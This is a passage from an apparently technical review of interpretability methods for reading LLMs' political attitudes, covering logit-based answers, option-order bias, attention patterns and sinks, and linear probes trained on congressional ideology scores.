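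Ahnert and colleagues advise against all three token-probability methods, which is a problem for research on model internals because it relies heavily on first-token logits. The study's accuracy scores measure how well a model imitates people, though, and a method could improve on this without measuring the model's own expressed attitudes more accurately. The low agreement is harder to dismiss. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size that most internal studies use, first-token answers often changed when only the order or labelling of the options changed.

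### How a model links a letter to its option

Answer letters cause trouble partly because the letter "B" comes before the text of option B. Since attention heads copy only from earlier positions, the residual stream at the letter can't contain information from that text, and the model has to connect the letter to the text at a later position.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, chooses an answer letter. They used exam questions on six topics and measured how much each part of the network added directly to the correct letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. Of the model's roughly 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from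 one prompt into another with a different correct answer, the model mostly gave the first prompt's letter.

The process seems to have two main steps. "Content gatherer" heads copy information from the text of the correct option to the final position. "Correct letter" heads at the final position then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy that letter to the output.

Lieberum and colleagues studied how the second group of heads picks the right letter by compressing their query and key vectors (the *q* and *k* of the attention formula) to three dimensions, which left performance on ordinary questions unchanged. There, the keys of the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner of the chosen letter. These vectors partly encode an item's position in the list, but they also depend on the letters themselves. When the researchers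 replaced A to D with random capitals, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance.

Lieberum and colleagues also found heads that attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct. They did not study survey bias, but such heads are plausible sources of it because they can raise a letter's logit regardless of the option's content. More direct evidence comes from GPT-2. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao greatly reduced the model's preference for "A" by changing a single vector in a feed-forward layer.

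Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly small mechanism in Olmo 7B Instruct, where a single head accounts for the decisive effect of layer 24. In later layers, one to four of the 32 heads per layer add noticeably to the letters' scores, while the feed-forward layers raise all four letters about equally. The labels affect the layer at which the choice becomes visible. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right set only at layer 29. A small Qwen model made the same switch at layer 23. Two models might therefore appear to decide at different depths merely because the labels are less familiar to one of them.

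Models also acquire the skill of linking letters to content separately from knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% on exam questions when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, but 32% when researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%, respectively. In the base version of Olmo 7B, accuracy on a simple colour-matching task jumped from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. A model without this skill chooses a letter largely out of habit, which may explain why A-bias was strongest in small models.

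### Earlier questions and answers

Survey answers also depend on which questions came before. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it followed Clinton's.

Such shifts tend to follow a rule called the QQ (quantum question) equality, which researchers derived from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. It states that the share of people who give *different* answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

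$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}) = 0$$

In the Gallup poll, the two shares were 0.221 and 0.225, so *q* was −0.004. The rule holds closely across 72 datasets from human respondents.

Kang tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 18 pairs of questions, many of them from old American polls. Kang recorded the probabilities for the first question, then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. In 13 pairs, *q* was outside a tolerance of 0.02.

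It is hard to conclude much from this, because in 17 of the 18 pairs the model put over 99% of its probability on one answer at most of the points measured, which left hardly any opinion distribution to test. The answer labels also affected the results. For one pair, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment of the letters A and B and +0.92 with the other. In 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters, swapping them changed whether the model passed.

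Passing would not have shown a human-like process either, because a respondent that sometimes just repeats its first answer also satisfies the rule exactly. Suppose it repeats the first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers independently, with probabilities *a* and *b* of saying yes to the two questions. The answers differ with probability (1 − *r*)[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*], which stays the same when *a* and *b* are exchanged, as the rule requires.

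Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the internal cause of such carry-over in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong asked a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, and then asked another question about chess. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, switching the inserted reply changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 in the smallest Qwen3 model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an earlier "yes" made the next "yes" less likely in 81% of pairs, so the effect isn't simply a pull towards consistency.

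Subtracting the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" gives a direction in the residual stream, much of which is shared across all topics. Ablating this shared direction across a band of layers left at most 15% of the effect in any model, while ablating a random direction left at least 75% in the instruct models. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the shared direction.

Later layers use the direction differently depending on the model and the prompt. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer shifted the second the same way in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Kang used the same model and also saw large changes between a direct question and a survey persona, so Kang's results may be less typical than they seem.

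Even a gentler version of the ablation, which spared the first token, reversed 40% of Qwen3 1.7B's answers to questions asked on their own. This side effect matters for attitudes because the direction apparently also carries part of that model's general tendency to say yes or no. Asking every question in a fresh conversation prevents carry-over between answers but leaves this tendency in place.

### Averaging over option orders

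The standard remedy for order and label bias is to ask each question with the options in different orders and average the results. With *k* options there are *k*! orders, which is 24 for four options and 720 for six. *CCD-Bench* used a design that needs fewer orders, in which each option appears equally often in each position. For scales from "agree" to "disagree", researchers usually just reverse the order, as *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) does with the Political Compass Test. Reversal can't correct a preference for the middle of a list, because the middle options stay in the middle.

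Take again the two invented models that answered the democracy question with logit gaps of 0.7 and −0.4. "A good democracy" was option A, so the gaps may contain a preference for a letter. Suppose each gap is the sum of a content preference *c* for democracy and a label bias *b* for "A". The gap in favour of democracy is then *c* + *b* when democracy is option A and *c* − *b* when it is option B. Let the first model have *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, and the second *c* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.5:

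| | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, democracy as A | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Probability of democracy | 67% | 40% | 27 points |
| Gap, democracy as B | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Probability of democracy | 43% | 65% | −22 points |
| Average gap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average probability | 55% | 52% | 2 points |

In the original order, the first model appears much more supportive of democracy, and in the reverse order the second one does. Averaging the two orders leaves a difference of 2 points. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from the answer letters, so researchers looking for its cause among political representations would have missed it.

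Averaging probabilities can also hide a real preference. If a model has *c* = 2 and *b* = 6, its gaps are 8 and −4, which give democracy probabilities of 99.97% and 1.8%. These average to 51%, so the model looks indifferent, but the average gap is 2, which corresponds to 88%. Strong letter preferences could therefore partly explain the near-equal probabilities that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found after averaging, at least in the small models, where A-bias was strongest. Researchers who have the logits can check this by averaging them as well.

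## What attention patterns can and cannot explain

Suppose a model answers the democracy question with "a good democracy" while its attention heads put a lot of weight on the word "economy". Anyone with the model's parameters can extract these attention weights and display them as colours over the words of the question. They don't fully show how the model reached its answer, because they cover only half of what a head does. They show which words the head draws information from, but not what information it passes on.

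### The pattern and the output

From the residual stream *x* at each position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

A softmax over the scaled products of queries and keys gives the attention pattern α. The values determine what the head copies, and a fourth matrix, *W<sub>O</sub>*, turns their weighted sum into the head's *output*, the vector that it adds to the residual stream:

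$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

Attention heads use one set of matrices to compute the attention pattern and another to compute the content they write into the residual stream, so two models can attend to the same words of a question and still write different content.

A hypothetical attention head at the final position of the democracy question has vectors of only two numbers each. The first number raises the logit of "A" (democracy) relative to "B", and the second affects neither logit.

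| Token | Attention weight | Vector *W<sub>O</sub>v* | Weight × vector | Effect on the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token | 0.80 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.04, 0.04) | +0.04 |
| "economy" | 0.15 | (0.2, 4.0) | (0.03, 0.60) | +0.03 |
| "democracy" | 0.05 | (6.0, 1.0) | (0.30, 0.05) | +0.30 |

The start token gets 80% of the attention but accounts for only about a tenth of the effect, because its vector is very short. "Economy" has a long vector, but nearly all of it lies in a direction that doesn't directly affect the answer letters, though a later layer might still use it. "Democracy" gets 5% of the attention and accounts for about 80% of the effect.

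Real heads behave like this too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head's output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and almost zero when it attends to the start token. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention the way the start token does an *attention sink*.

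Sinks still matter to how the model works. Attention weights add up to one, so attention that goes to the sink is unavailable to other tokens, and Barbero and colleagues argue that this keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending together. In small models that they trained with a start token always in first place, removing that token raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. A sink can also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the first token carries global information that shapes the output. Researchers therefore have to measure what a head copies from a sink rather than assume it copies nothing.

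Attention patterns can also be confusing because heads attend to positions rather than words. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position also contains information that earlier heads copied there. In the multiple-choice experiments by Wong and colleagues, for example, the model's choice was readable at the line break after the last option. On an attention map, a head that copied the choice from there would appear to attend to the line break.

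### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers much smaller and simpler than current language models. They found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of how much each word mattered. They also found very different attention patterns that left the prediction almost unchanged. They reasoned that if a classifier rates a film review as positive whether it attends to "brilliant" or to "and", its attention to "brilliant" can't be the explanation of the rating.

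Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the rest of the network. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text with the same parameters it uses for everything else, so it may never produce a pattern that someone inserts by hand. They also argued that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so the existence of alternatives doesn't refute it. When they tested both kinds of pattern in a simpler network, the artificial patterns performed worse than the learned ones, which suggests that the learned weights contained information about the task.

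Jain and Wallace showed that one can't infer from an attention pattern alone that a prediction depended on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who were partly answering a different question, showed that patterns still have some value. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the doubts about patterns helped move the field towards changing or removing attention heads and observing the result. Some researchers combine the two approaches. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out the sentences of a court case that seem to matter most, then checks whether the prediction changes without them.

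### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied a similar check to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention, averaged over all heads and layers. They deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, and calculated how much of the original prediction survived:

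$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here *s* is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. Any two words might do fairly well, so they repeated the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of these random selections that the attention-based selection beats. A win rate of 50% means that attention is no better than chance.

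On English texts, with deletion, attention did better than chance in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task, though often only slightly. Win rates ranged from 44% to 95%. They varied even more in other languages, as these three models show:

| Win rate of attention (deletion) | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 81% | 39% | 45% | 49% | 73% | 63% |
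| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 83% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 66% | 53% | 60% | 57% | 73% |

In Llama, attention is a good guide to what matters in the French texts but a worse guide than random selection in the German ones, while in Qwen it works best in German. These differences mix language with type of text, because the French texts are film reviews and the German ones are customer feedback. Some figures also look unstable, since Basu and Chakraborty report a win rate of 16% for GPT-2 in French but 49% in a separate analysis that kept the same share of tokens.

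The win rate also depends on how the test is run. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 3B's win rate was 86% when the remaining tokens were deleted and 43% when they were replaced. Qwen's was 77% or 78% either way. Rewording the prompt moved GPT-2's win rate on short reviews between 43% and 73%. None of these tasks involved opinion questions, and averaging over all heads may hide a few whose attention is informative. Still, comparing average attention in Llama and Qwen on a survey question assumes that it is equally informative in both models, and these results make that doubtful.

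Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax in four base models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. This raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24% in the two models for which they give figures. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT 1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. In Llama 3.2 3B, predictions seemed to get worse, though they completed only two runs. Inserting new commas between clauses, however, improved predictions in several models. They conclude that such tokens help because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

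This conclusion is probably too strong. They verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, and they pushed all heads in the same direction, so useful and harmful changes could have offset each other. Another of their arguments seems to support the opposite conclusion. They note that OPT recalled facts from 80 tokens back more reliably than Llama 3.2 1B (84% against 59%), and that attention declined more steeply with distance in Llama. If attention mattered, we would expect the model that keeps more attention on distant tokens to recall them better.

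There is also good evidence that attention matters in particular heads. Sun and colleagues, for example, found a handful of heads responsible for the effect of persuasive passages. An average over a thousand heads could easily miss a change in where those few attend.

Average attention can be almost the same even when a model's behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. When the model was under strong pressure to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 1.2% of the attention at the point of decision in cases where the model obeyed, and 1.1% in cases where it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both.

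### Comparing models on a survey question

The same kind of measurement would suit an opinion survey. A researcher would divide the prompt into parts, such as the description of a persona, the topic word, each answer option and the rest. For each part *c*, they would add up the attention that it receives from the final position *T* and average over the *H* heads of layer *l*:

$$S_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in c} \alpha_{Tj}^{(l,h)}$$

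If each token belongs to exactly one part, the shares in each layer add up to one. Models with different numbers of layers can be compared at the same relative depth, for example layer 16 of 32 with layer 12 of 24.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, used a related measure to compare two languages within one model. Their 400 examples are short causal chains such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", in matching English and Chinese versions, each followed by a question about the final result. They divided each into 13 parts and calculated, for every head and part,

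$$r_c = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} \frac{\sum_{j>i} \alpha_{ji}}{\sum_{j>i} \sum_{k} \alpha_{jk}}$$

where |*c*| is the number of tokens in the part. The weights from each position add up to one, so the denominator is just the number of positions after token *i*. The fraction is therefore the average attention that later positions pay to that token. The sum of *r<sub>c</sub>* over all heads in a layer is what they call the Relative Component Attention Ratio. Because it is a sum, a model with 32 heads per layer would tend to score twice as high as one with 16, so a comparison between models should use the average instead.

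In Qwen1.5 1.8B, the ratios rose and fell across the layers in much the same way in both languages. The model paid more attention to subjects and the words for "once" and "if" in Chinese, and more to verbs, "then" and "therefore" in English. Wang and colleagues then reversed the chains so that the final effect came first. They compared the layer-by-layer attention to cause, intermediate effect and final effect using SVCCA, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers correlate after suitable rotation. Similarity was 0.73 between the normal English and Chinese versions, 0.64 between normal and reversed English, and about 0.46 between normal and reversed Chinese. Reversing the chains lowered accuracy from 91% to 88.5% in English and from 91% to about 77% in Chinese.

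They take this parallel as a sign that the attention patterns are critical to the model's reasoning. The evidence is weak, because it comes from four conditions and they did not change the attention to see whether accuracy would change too. Their results for a larger model, Qwen1.5 7B, count against this interpretation. Its attention also shifted markedly when they reversed the chains, especially in Chinese, but its accuracy in Chinese rose slightly, from 93.5% to 95.5%.

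Heavy attention to the first token, known as an attention sink, may also have affected the comparison, since the paper made no correction for it. The paper reports that, in reversed Chinese chains, the model attends too much to the final effect at the start of the sentence, as if it expected a cause there. If nothing preceded the chain in the prompt, an attention sink would produce some of the same pattern, but it wouldn't readily explain why the effect was weaker in English.

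Sinks are a bigger problem when comparing models, because their strength varies so much from one model to another. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B put more than 80% of their attention on the start token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Architecture also affects sink strength. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with an additional gate that scales each head's output up or down. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also makes the attention pattern a less reliable guide to a head's output, because a gated head can attend strongly to an answer option and pass on almost nothing.

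Two invented models show what this does to a comparison:

| Part of the prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1, first token excluded | Model 2, first token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 80% | 40% | | |
| Persona | 2% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Topic word | 3% | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Answer options | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Other text | 5% | 15% | 25% | 25% |

The models differ only in how much attention goes to the first token, which makes Model 2 appear to put three times as much attention on the persona, the topic and the options. Excluding that token and rescaling the remaining weights solves this problem, but researchers should average over heads before rescaling. If they rescale each head separately, a head with 99% of its attention on the first token and 0.5% on the topic word will appear to have half of its attention on the topic, even if it writes almost nothing. A better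 measure would multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies, ‖*W<sub>O</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*‖, before calculating the shares. This still ignores the vector's direction, which distinguished "economy" from "democracy" in the first example.

Different tokenizers also make attention harder to compare across models. Suppose the word "immigration" receives 6% of the attention in two models, but is one token in the first and three in the second. The average per token, which Wang and colleagues use, would be 6% in the first model and 2% in the second. Summing the attention across tokens avoids this but tends to give longer parts of the prompt higher totals, so it works best for comparing the same part across models. The problem is greater in multilingual surveys. By Basu and Chakraborty's count, Hindi takes 8.1 times as many tokens per character as English in GPT-2, but only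 2.5 times as many in Llama 3.

An attention head in one model, such as head 5 in layer 20 of Llama, has no particular counterpart in another, such as Qwen, because each model's heads acquire their functions during its own training. Researchers can average over layers, but they risk losing the few heads that matter. They can also match heads by function, such as copying the chosen option. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads through their weights, but this method is hard to extend to separately trained models because their residual streams use different coordinates. The base and instruct versions of one model are much easier to compare because they normally share a tokenizer and the instruct version starts from the base version's weights.

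Heads within a model also duplicate one another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, in Llama 3.1 8B, a linear formula can predict a typical head's keys from those of five other heads, with an average R² of 0.76 (1 would be perfect). This redundancy is almost absent before training. Twenty heads that attend to the topic word may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence, and removing one may change nothing because others do the same thing. Heads with similar attention can still produce different outputs. As OLMo 2 trained, its heads derived their keys from increasingly overlapping parts of the residual stream, but continued to derive their values from largely separate parts.

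### Attention and expressed attitudes

No published study appears to have linked differences in attention weights to differences in models' answers on opinion surveys. Sun and Kok (2024) probably came closest in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, with an experiment on questions that have right answers. They added the sentence "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious to hear what you think" to a question whose answer was A. They then measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the letters "A" and "B" in the last layer, averaged over heads.

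In Vicuna 7B, the attention on "B" rose from 1.1% to 2.0%, and the attention on "A" fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. In Mistral 7B, the attention on "B" rose from 0.07% to 2.3%. Sun and Kok take this as a sign that the models had come to favour the wrong answer. But they summed the attention on every "B" in the prompt, and the new sentence contains another "B" near the end. Any sentence that mentioned "(B)", even "I doubt that the answer is (B)", would probably have caused some of the increase, and they could have measured how much by using such a sentence as a control.

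The measurement has other weaknesses. The numbers come from a single example and only from the last layer, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the choice of letter to middle or later-middle layers in other models. The prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so its last token produced the first word of the reasoning, not the answer. Attention during the reasoning did turn towards "B" near the end, but by then the model may have already reached its answer and been about to write it.

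Research on political attitudes has mostly used internal states other than attention patterns. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* shifts models' political answers by changing the outputs of selected heads. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, look for directions that represent political concepts in eight open models. Other studies report heads that predict a politician's ideology, or a head whose geometry resembles survey data, but these findings also describe the heads' outputs. A "political head" identified from its output might attend to party names, to the whole question or mainly to punctuation.

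Researchers could test whether attention patterns matter by swapping them between two runs of the same model. They could ask the democracy question once with a conservative persona and once with a progressive one, worded so that both prompts have the same number of tokens. They would then use the first run's attention patterns in the second run and leave the second run's values unchanged. If the answer moved towards the conservative persona's answer, the persona would be affecting it partly by changing where the heads attend. If the answer moved only when they swapped the values instead, what the heads copy would matter more. Researchers can't swap patterns between Llama and Qwen, because the two models' heads don't correspond, but they could run the test within each model and compare the results.

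## Reading political position from activations with probes

Researchers mostly use linear probes to look for political positions in a model's activations. Much of the later work follows the experiment in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025), which tested whether a probe could predict a person's politics from the outputs of individual attention heads when the model was about to quote that person.

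### One regression per attention head

The labels came from DW-NOMINATE, which places members of the US Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. Members who usually vote together get similar scores. Kim and colleagues used the scores of 552 people from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including the president.

For each lawmaker, the researchers asked the model to generate a statement by that person and started its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at that point, before the model wrote any of the statement. The next word depends on who is speaking, so this is a good place to look for information about the speaker. They used three models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, Mistral Instruct, and Vicuna, which other developers made from Llama 2. Each has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each model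 produced 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers per lawmaker.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a separate ridge regression for each head:

$$\hat{y}_i = \theta^\top x_i, \qquad \min_\theta \; \sum_i \left(y_i - \theta^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the head's output for lawmaker *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, and θ contains 128 weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe with this many weights and a few hundred examples would partly fit noise in the sample. In Llama 2, the best head's score fell from 0.854 with λ = 1 to 0.798 with no penalty. The fitted θ is also a direction, and outputs further along it have more conservative predicted scores.

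To test the probes, the researchers split the lawmakers at random into two halves, fitted the probes on one half, predicted the scores of the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and true scores put the lawmakers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct | Vicuna 7B |
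|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head (its layer) | 0.854 (15) | 0.846 (16) | 0.861 (24) |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best head with shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Same 32 heads, US news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and rated slant | 0.609 | 0.405 | 0.394 |

In all three models, probes on many of the heads in layers 10 to 20 reached correlations of about 0.8. The information is spread across many heads rather than confined to a few "political heads", because the average prediction of the 512 best heads in Llama 2, half of its heads, still correlated at 0.85. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones, which supports the idea that the models encode the political scale as a direction.

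Llama 2 and Vicuna also share four of their ten most predictive heads, whereas two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The shared heads probably already encoded political position before the models' separate chat training.

A rank correlation of 0.85 sounds like a fine-grained reading of ideology, but much of it could come from party alone. The two parties in that Congress were of similar size and hardly overlapped on the scale. If a probe separates two equal, non-overlapping parties perfectly, its overall correlation is

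$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\, r$$

where *r* is the average rank correlation within the parties. A probe that knew only the party and ordered each party's members at random would therefore score 0.75. The scores of 0.85 to 0.89 imply an *r* of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so the heads probably do encode differences within parties, though much less precisely than the headline figures suggest. Kim and colleagues don't report the within-party correlations, which would settle this.

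The probes, which were fitted on lawmakers, were also tested on news outlets and foreign political parties. For each of 400 American news outlets, the model's reply was started with "[outlet] reported that" and the probes were applied without refitting. Their predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels each include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning reviewer. For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation in Llama 2 was only 0.53. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, though each of these countries had only a handful of parties, and it was negative in some other countries.

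Finally, Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of θ to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the 1,134 resulting texts, which became more conservative as the multiple grew. In Llama 2, steering worked in the first 21 layers (a correlation of 0.54) but had almost no effect from layer 22 onwards. Yet a head in layer 26 was the model's seventh most predictive, another sign that steering the most predictive heads doesn't always work best.

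### Party from a single tweet

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on political language instead of names, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, each labelled with the author's party. When Tam showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time.

Tam then fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict the party from the residual stream at the tweet's last token, and evaluated each regression by its *AUC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers and passed 0.92 at layer 14. At layer 18, which Tam chose for later interventions, it was 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation.

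Tam concludes that the model encodes far more partisan information than it reports. The gap is real, but comparing the AUC of 0.945 with 64.4% exaggerates it, because an AUC is not a share of correct answers. Tam also reports that the two parties' average scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would classify about 83% of tweets correctly.

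The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets in each round of cross-validation, while the model got no examples. The probe could therefore learn from these labels which themes happened to separate the parties in these years. Giving the model some labelled tweets in the prompt would make the test fairer. A classifier trained on word counts alone would also be a useful baseline, since a tweet's vocabulary often reveals the party.

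The probe seems to pick up partly on subject matter. Tam trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same activations and examined the ten features with the most weight in predicting party. Five had a recognisable partisan theme. The 30 tweets that most activated one of these five were all Republican attacks on the administration over issues such as the tax authority, immigration and energy. For another, all 30 were Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy.

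A simpler direction, from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, reached an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but the trained probe's higher AUC doesn't show it, because the probe is also a single direction and can do better just by cancelling noise.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. A tweet's party adds *p* to the first (+1 for Republicans, −1 for Democrats), and its topic adds the same amount *t* to both, giving (*p* + *t*, *t*). The party averages differ only in the first number, but that number predicts party poorly if *t* varies a lot. A trained probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly *p*. Removing the probe's direction from the activation gives (*t* + *p*/2, *t* + *p*/2). The probe's output is then zero for every tweet,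 but each number still contains *p*/2, which later layers could use.

This may partly explain why removing the direction at layer 18 gave Tam uneven results. After the removal, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical sentence. But it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", and "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning of a public health crisis. Tam suggests that partisanship may have further dimensions, that later layers may restore it, or that a left lean may be spread throughout the weights. The Medicare completion leans right, so it fits the last suggestion badly. The published examples don't include the unmodified model's completions, so readers can't see how much the removal changed.

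Pushing activations along the direction usually had the expected effect, but one push to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare. Pushing also sometimes made the model attribute invented quotations to real politicians of the matching party.

### Four dimensions instead of one

A single left-right axis works well for Congress because American politicians tend to hold their positions in bundles. Hu and colleagues argue that it can mix up concepts that a model represents separately. They split politics into four dimensions, each with a left and a right pole:

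- economic: equality or market;
- diplomatic: globe or nation;
- civil: liberty or authority;
- society: progress or tradition.

GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 statements on 970 news headlines, arguing both sides of each. Three methods were then used to look for the corresponding directions in eight Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes identified the side of new statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Differences between group averages achieved 64% to 92%. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels for the two sides, achieved 50% to 84%. These figures are for the best layer of each model, so they are somewhat optimistic.

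The main example of mixed concepts comes from layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, where the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a cosine similarity of 0.85. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. However, these directions came from principal component analysis, the least accurate of the three methods, so the early similarity may reflect something other than politics. The later separation also came from the model's computation across layers, not from the four-way division.

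Better evidence comes from statements outside the training set that GPT-4o wrote. These were based on a political quiz called 8values and a media-bias exercise. In Llama 3 8B, a probe trained on a single left-right axis became less accurate on these statements, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. The test isn't fully independent, because Hu and colleagues also took their definitions of the dimensions from 8values.

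How a probe classifies a statement depends on how its labels define left and right. Hu and colleagues count liberty as left, even on guns and free speech, where American conservatives often appeal to liberty. A statement in favour of gun rights could therefore count as left for their civil probe and as right for a probe trained on Congress, and each probe would be correct by its own labels.

They also ended each test statement with the words "The leaning is", which prompt the model to classify the statement. An accurate probe at that point shows that the model can tell a left-wing statement from a right-wing one, but not which of them it would endorse.

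### The European Parliament

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of Kim and colleagues with 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004. The members' left-right scores come from their votes, using the same method as DW-NOMINATE. Nourji trained new probes on three models and tested earlier Congresses in case the models knew less about politicians of that period.

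| Best single head | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
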